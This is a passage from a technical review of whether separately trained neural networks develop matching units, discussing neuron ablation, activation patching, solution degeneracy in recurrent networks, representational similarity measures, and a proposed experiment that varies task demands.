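Agreement between networks also depends on the inputs. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifiers on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with inverted colours. Early layers stayed about as similar across networks as before, but deeper layers diverged, especially on sets where accuracy was low. Units that match on ordinary photographs may therefore not match on sketches. This is consistent with the exact theorem, which guarantees a match only on the task's own inputs.

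### Do matching neurons affect the output?

All of this evidence concerns neurons' activity. Two neurons can respond to the same inputs and still affect the output differently if their outgoing weights differ. In the exact theorem, agreement at the next layer rules this out, but a correlation between two neurons doesn't show how later layers use them. To find out what a neuron does, one has to change it and see how the output changes.

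Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing all of them changed the predictions substantially, and those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. They report that removing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little.

The second result is surprising, since the other neurons make up about 95 per cent of the total. If GPT-2 Small keeps nearly the same predictions without them, it needs at most about 6 per cent of its MLP units. That would be far below what Yamins and Nayebi suspect for large models, and it would mean that most of the neurons that matter do recur. The result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

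The comparison also doesn't control for weight size. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so we would expect removing one to do more damage than removing a typical neuron, even if recurrence itself made no difference. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of universal and other neurons with similar weights. The experiment also removed neurons in groups, so it shows that universal neurons matter collectively in each model, but not that a neuron and its partner in another model have the same effect.

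### Equal accuracy with different working parts

A more precise method is to transplant activity from one run of a network into another. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find the smallest set of components that carries the answer to a task.

Researchers trained 30 gated recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of ones so far in a six-digit binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. To test whether particular hidden units carried the running answer, the researchers copied those units' values from one run into another. For example, a network that has read 101, which has an even number of ones, and will next read 011 should finish with "even". The researchers replaced the values of some of its hidden units with those from a run in which it had read 100, which has an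 odd number of ones. If those units carry the running answer, the network should now finish with "odd".

Two units were enough in ten networks to reach the required success rate of 90 per cent over all 512 combinations of sequences. Nineteen networks needed three units, and one needed four. The networks stored the answer in different numbers of units even though they had the same architecture, task and perfect scores. Because these networks have multiplicative gates, the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi do not apply to them.

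Part of this variation comes from the cut-off. A network whose best set of three units succeeds 89 per cent of the time needs a fourth, while one at 91 per cent does not. He et al. observed one network go from needing four units to needing three between two training checkpoints, with almost no change in accuracy.

They did the same for attention heads, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who received something. Two prompts were identical except for which name was repeated, so the correct answers differed. The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last token with those from the other prompt, and counted a success if the model switched to the other answer.

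GPT-2 Small needed three heads. Five other models with the same architecture, trained with one recipe and differing only in seed, each needed two. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate. GPT-2 Small may have needed a third head because it was trained with a different recipe. Establishing whether the two heads in one model correspond to the two in another requires comparing what the heads do, because their positions in the network wouldn't show this.

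Ten training runs of Pythia-160M, which also differed only in seed, varied much more, with accuracy between 91 and 99 per cent on the same kind of task.

| Heads needed | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| At least 3 (smallest set found: 5) | 1 |

The cut-off can't explain all of this. The best single head in one run carried the answer on 99.4 per cent of prompts, while the best in another did so on only 23.6 per cent. No head in the second run can do the first head's job alone, even if their activity looks similar.

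The responsible heads can also change within a single run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent, and the smallest set they found grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times. A researcher who described the circuit at one checkpoint could find a different one later in the same run.

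These results show that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the same number of heads, or the same division of labour, will recur. They are consistent with the bound for attention heads because the theorem assumes that two networks agree almost perfectly at the input and output of a block, and preferring the right name to the wrong one is much weaker agreement. The counts also measure different things, since a small set of heads may be enough to switch the answer while many others contribute to the model's other predictions.

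Small samples of prompts can also make two identical networks appear to need different numbers of heads. He and colleagues considered sets of heads whose true success rate was half a percentage point below the cut-off. These sets were wrongly judged large enough in 38 per cent of tests on 100 prompts and 16 per cent of tests on 2,000 prompts.

Combining the two methods would directly test whether function recurs. One could take a neuron in one model, find the neuron in a second model whose activity matches it best, remove each from its own model, and compare how the two models' predictions change on the same text. Repeating this with randomly chosen pairs that have similar activity levels and weights would show how much of the agreement comes from the match.

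## Do trained networks agree more when the task demands more?

The counts of recurring units so far all come from fixed tasks. The contravariance principle also predicts that separately trained networks should become more alike if we make their task more demanding and change nothing else. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this on 3,400 recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. "Solution degeneracy" is their term for how much networks that solve the same task differ.

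### Recurrent networks under growing demands

Most of the networks had 128 hidden units with the nonlinearity tanh, updated at each time step by

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b),$$

and a linear readout that turned the hidden values into outputs. Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks from different starting weights on each version of each task. They stopped each one soon after its error fell below a fixed threshold, so the networks they compared had similar losses.

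| Task | What the network has to do | How the demands rose |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Remember the last nonzero signal, $+1$ or $-1$, on each channel | From 3 channels to 32 |
| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses was larger, after a delay | More channels, a longer delay or an extra output |
| Sine wave | Produce a wave at the frequency given by the input | More channels |
| Path integration | Track a position from speed and direction | From two dimensions to three |

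The extra output in delayed discrimination was the size of the difference between the pulses.

The flip-flop task comes closest to varying how many units a network uses. A linear readout can't produce 32 independent outputs accurately from fewer than 32 hidden units. Increasing the number of outputs to 32 therefore raises the share of the layer that the task requires from at least 2 per cent to at least 25 per cent. A longer delay also makes a task harder, but it doesn't obviously require more units.

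Huang and colleagues compared the networks in three ways. For *behaviour*, they doubled the length of the sequences (or of the delay, in delayed discrimination) and measured how much the error varied from network to network. For *dynamics*, they fitted a matrix to each network's activity that predicts the next state from recent ones, then found the rotation or reflection that brought two networks' matrices closest together. For *weights*, they took the distance between recurrent weight matrices after the best reordering $P$ of the units:

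$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P \big\|W_1 - P^\top W_2 P\big\|.$$

As the number of channels or dimensions rose, the dynamics became more alike in all four tasks and errors on the longer sequences varied less, but the weights became less alike. Lengthening the delay or adding the extra output had the same three effects. The pattern in dynamics and weights also appeared in a smaller test with GRUs and in networks that predicted a chaotic system.

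### Do diverging weights count against recurrence?

Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts this result. A hard task constrains the computation, but many sets of weights can carry it out, because units can be reordered, rescaled, duplicated or left unused. But a unit's connections are part of what it does, so if harder tasks make those connections differ more between networks, the result could also mean that fewer units have true counterparts.

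Yamins and Nayebi's explanation doesn't fit these networks very well. The distance measure already allows for reordered units, and tanh units can't be rescaled. Spare units do leave some weights free to vary, but a harder task should leave fewer of the 128 units spare and so reduce this freedom.

Other features of the measure offer a better defence. It doesn't allow for sign flips, which leave a tanh network's function unchanged. Consider these recurrent weights for two units:

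$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 1\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -1\\ -1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the second unit's bias, input weights and readout weights change sign too, the networks behave identically. Yet their distance is 2.83 under either ordering, while each matrix has a norm of only 1.58. Doubling all the weights in both networks would double the distance, but the two would still behave identically to each other. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values. If the weights also grew larger, that alone could have increased the distance.

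Weights can also differ without affecting activity. For example, two identical units can divide the same total outgoing weight between them in different proportions. Units that match perfectly across networks can therefore have different connections, so the growing distance between weights is weak evidence against recurrence.

The growing similarity in dynamics is equally weak evidence for it. The comparison ignores rotations, so it can't identify units, and it doesn't establish weak alignment either. Suppose one network stores a pulse of size $f$ as a value that starts at $f$ and halves at every step, while another stores it as a value that starts at $f^2$ and also halves at every step. Their dynamics match exactly, but no affine map turns $f$ into $f^2$ for all pulse sizes.

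Huang and colleagues also compared the activity itself using SVCCA, which finds the main directions of each network's activity and measures how well linear combinations of them correlate between networks. Of their measures, SVCCA is the closest to weak alignment, and it did not consistently follow the trend. They argue that recurrent networks compute through changes in their state, so comparing static activity misses what matters. That may be right, but the theorem that matches units assumes agreement in the activity.

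### The task or the training?

Harder tasks also changed how the networks learned. A network can solve an easy task largely with its initial random features (lazy learning), but a harder task forces it to change them (feature learning). In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that this partly explains why the weights diverge, since networks that move further from different starting points can end up further apart.

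To separate the two influences, Huang and colleagues kept each task the same and increased feature learning by changing how they scaled the network's output and learning rate. The networks' dynamics again became more alike and their weights less alike. Some of the original trend may therefore reflect how far training moved the networks, rather than how few solutions the task allowed. But more feature learning made errors on longer sequences vary more, whereas harder tasks made them vary less.

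Wider networks had more similar dynamics and behaviour when the strength of feature learning was held roughly constant. This is compatible with $m/d$ falling with width, because that ratio is only a guaranteed minimum. Their weights also appeared more alike, but the measure is misleading. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divide the distance by the number of weights, so the result would halve each time the width doubled even if the typical difference between two corresponding weights stayed the same.

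Penalties that made the weights sparse or low-rank made networks more similar in weights, dynamics and behaviour. This fits the earlier result for one-input ReLU networks, where a weight penalty could determine which gates the network used even when the task did not.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that training narrows the choice of solutions. It describes a method that trains networks one after another on the same task and penalises each new one if its activity can be predicted linearly from that of the earlier networks. The later networks still solved standard neuroscience tasks, but in different ways. Ordinary networks tend to hold a memory in a stable state, while these kept it in activity that changed continually. Some also did better under difficult new conditions.

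The penalty acts directly against weak alignment, so these tasks allow solutions that ordinary training rarely finds. The contravariance principle concerns how the range of solutions changes with the task, so this result doesn't refute it. One could test the principle by applying the same method to flip-flop tasks with 3, 8, 16 and 32 channels. If the principle is right, networks that solve the task with linearly unpredictable activity should become harder to find as the number of channels grows.

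A task may also constrain one part of a network more than another. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that the group of neurons producing the theta rhythm was relatively independent of the others in most training runs, while other aspects of the networks' organisation varied. Averaging over the whole network could hide such a difference.

### Equal accuracy after different histories

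In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) asked whether a shared final task can erase the effects of earlier training. Mutlu trained pairs of small convolutional networks that started with identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

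Mutlu called a pair matched if both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard within 10,000 training steps. Their internal difference, defined as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, was still 0.139 on average, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for 3.06 per cent of images.

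The difference persisted with more training. In five pairs that continued to 50,000 steps, it averaged 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end, though five pairs are too few to establish that it was growing. It also didn't depend on learning different digits first. It was 0.162 in matched pairs whose early tasks were upright and rotated versions of all ten digits.

These networks don't come close to satisfying the theorem's premise. After 10,000 steps, the average accuracies for the two histories were 98.60 and 98.48 per cent, so their error rates add up to 2.91 per cent. The networks disagreed on 2.74 per cent of images. If both figures come from the same test images, the paired networks were both wrong on at most 0.17 per cent of them, so each network correctly classified most of the images that the other got wrong. The theorem also requires all ten scores to agree up to an affine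 map, not just the chosen digit.

We also can't learn much about individual units from the internal difference. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with equal variance. If we double one ReLU unit's activity and halve its outgoing weights, the function stays the same and both units still match, but CKA falls to 0.857. That is a difference of 0.143 on Mutlu's scale, slightly more than the average for the matched pairs. The real networks surely differ in other ways too, since they give different answers, but we can't work out from the score how many units recur.

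Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on one frozen layer from each of the two training histories to test how much class information it contained. With 500 labelled examples per digit, accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points. So both layers contained nearly the same usable information about the digits, even though they arranged it differently.

The persistence is less surprising given how the networks trained. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, the error signal is weak, and Mutlu used no weight decay, which might have kept changing the units. Repeating the experiment with weight decay would show whether the two histories eventually lead to the same units. Replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which lets a small signal through when a unit is off, reduced the difference at 50,000 steps from 0.155 to 0.115. The difference fell in all five pairs, but the usual significance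 tests were inconclusive. Recognising these digits is also easy for a layer of 128 units, so the contravariance principle wouldn't predict much agreement.

### Noise and the number of examples

In practice, networks often learn from different samples of data that contain errors. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied how this affects the networks' agreement. In the simplest case, the target output is a fixed linear function of $d$ inputs plus random noise, and two linear networks, each with one hidden layer, learn from separate samples of $n$ examples.

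Let $S$ be the signal-to-noise ratio and $\alpha = n/d$. Under some simplifying assumptions, Umar and Laio calculated the correlation between the features the two networks learn:

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}} \;\;\text{for } \alpha > 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha S}{S + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \;\;\text{for } \alpha < 1.$$

With 200 inputs, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Correlation at $S = 1$ | Correlation at $S = 5$ |
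|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 180 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Less noise always makes the networks more alike, but adding data can first make them less alike. The agreement disappears at 200 examples, where the network can only just fit every noisy example exactly. The inputs barely vary along some directions, and fitting the noise there takes large weights. If an input is 0.1 and the noise in its output is 0.5, an exact fit changes the weight by 5. Each network is trained on data with different noise, so the errors in its weights are different too. With many more examples than inputs, the noise averages out.

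Umar and Laio found a similar dip in agreement in ReLU networks with 20 hidden units, near the point where the number of examples equals the number of weights, though some agreement remained. They also trained convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and replaced some labels with random ones. The networks agreed less when more labels were random, and agreement was again lowest near the point where they were barely able to memorise their training data.

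These measurements compare which inputs each network places close together, so they don't identify units. They do show that a demand makes networks more alike only if the networks share it. In Nakhleh and colleagues' experiment, fitting 100 extra tasks with random labels made the learned surfaces nearly identical because every run had to fit the same labels. Here, each network has to memorise its own errors, which drives the networks apart.

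Good performance isn't a reliable guide to agreement either. With more examples than weights, networks trained at different noise levels had similar test errors, but the ones with less noise agreed more. Braun (2025) similarly found that robustness to noise in the weights constrains a network's representations, but the level of generalisation error and robustness to noisy inputs do not. For example, two identical units can split an outgoing weight of 3 into 10 and $-7$, or into 1.5 each. Errors of 1 per cent in each weight could change the total by 0.17 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, so requiring robustness to weight noise can rule out the first solution.

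### Do broader tasks leave fewer solutions?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks with different training data and objectives, including vision and language models, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests this happens partly because fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. As evidence, it reports that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of a standard set of tasks also agreed more with one another about which images were neighbours. But the models differed in architecture, training objective and data as well as competence, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of supporting more tasks.

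*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* tests that effect more directly. Its transformers learned geometry problems about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two of them. They received code numbers for the cities, not coordinates. Models trained on two tasks each were more alike than models trained on one, even when they had no task in common. With two or three tasks, the average CKA was about 0.85 in most of the layers examined, so the third task added little there.

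Single-task models also reached high accuracy, except on one task that the transformers couldn't learn alone, so better performance alone can't explain the increase. The increase is good evidence that training on more tasks makes whole representations more alike, at least in small models that share an architecture, but CKA can't show whether the same units recurred.

Evidence from large language models is less favourable. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Learning to predict text made the models less alike on this measure, even though the task is very broad. The paper attributes the initial similarity to features that transformers share, and what remains after training to shared architecture and data. Trained models can therefore score highly without the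 task having made them alike, and raw CKA can fall even if they have just as many units in common.

Whether stronger models agree more also depends on which kind of agreement is measured, as the tests by Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues showed. Shi and colleagues argue that the objective determines some kinds of agreement and the training procedure determines others. In a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, the final linear layer can undo any invertible change to the compressed code. The objective therefore does not fix the distances between codes, and the training procedure determines whether those distances agree from run to run.

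### Varying the budget directly

None of these studies varies how many units a network can use while keeping its width fixed, then counts the units that match across networks. Huang and colleagues came closest with the flip-flop task, and their trained networks could be reused for this test. It would pair hidden units by their activity, allowing for sign flips, and compare the number of matches with the number after a random rotation.

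A cleaner test would use a task whose budget we can calculate. A network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units would receive 256 independent inputs, each drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and would have to output the absolute values of the first $N$. It would also have a direct linear connection from inputs to outputs, so that no unit is needed just to pass a signal along.

This takes exactly $N$ used gates if the squared error, summed over the outputs, is below $\tfrac{1}{12}$. With fewer gates, some weighted combination of the outputs would have no corners, and the best straight-line fit to its correct values has an error of at least $\tfrac{1}{12}$. Setting $N$ to 8, 32 and 128 would therefore make $m/d$ about 3, 12.5 and 50 per cent.

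Two precautions would make the results easier to interpret:

- Every version should have 128 outputs, with the absolute values repeated as often as necessary. Otherwise the number of outputs would change along with the budget.
- All the networks should receive the inputs after the same random rotation. Without it, Adam might line units up with the inputs for reasons unrelated to the task.

One would then train perhaps 20 networks for each $N$, remove idle units, merge duplicates and count the remaining units that match between each pair of networks. One would also need to compare the networks' outputs on new inputs, because the guarantee depends on how closely those outputs agree.

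If the outputs agree closely enough, the theorem guarantees that at least $N$ units match, but it doesn't predict how many others will. If the number of matches stays close to $N$, the task's demands largely determine how much recurs. If about 200 units match whether $N$ is 8 or 128, something else must be responsible, such as the optimizer or the distribution of inputs, since those are the same in every version. If fewer than $N$ match, the remaining error in the outputs was too large for the guarantee to apply, and the number of misses would put an upper limit on the unknown constant $\kappa$.

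The same design could be extended to photographs by keeping the images and the network fixed and increasing the number of independent labels the network must predict, such as the object, its colour and its position. With photographs, retraining the network at smaller widths would give only an upper limit on $m$, so a low number of matches would be harder to interpret than in the version with absolute values.
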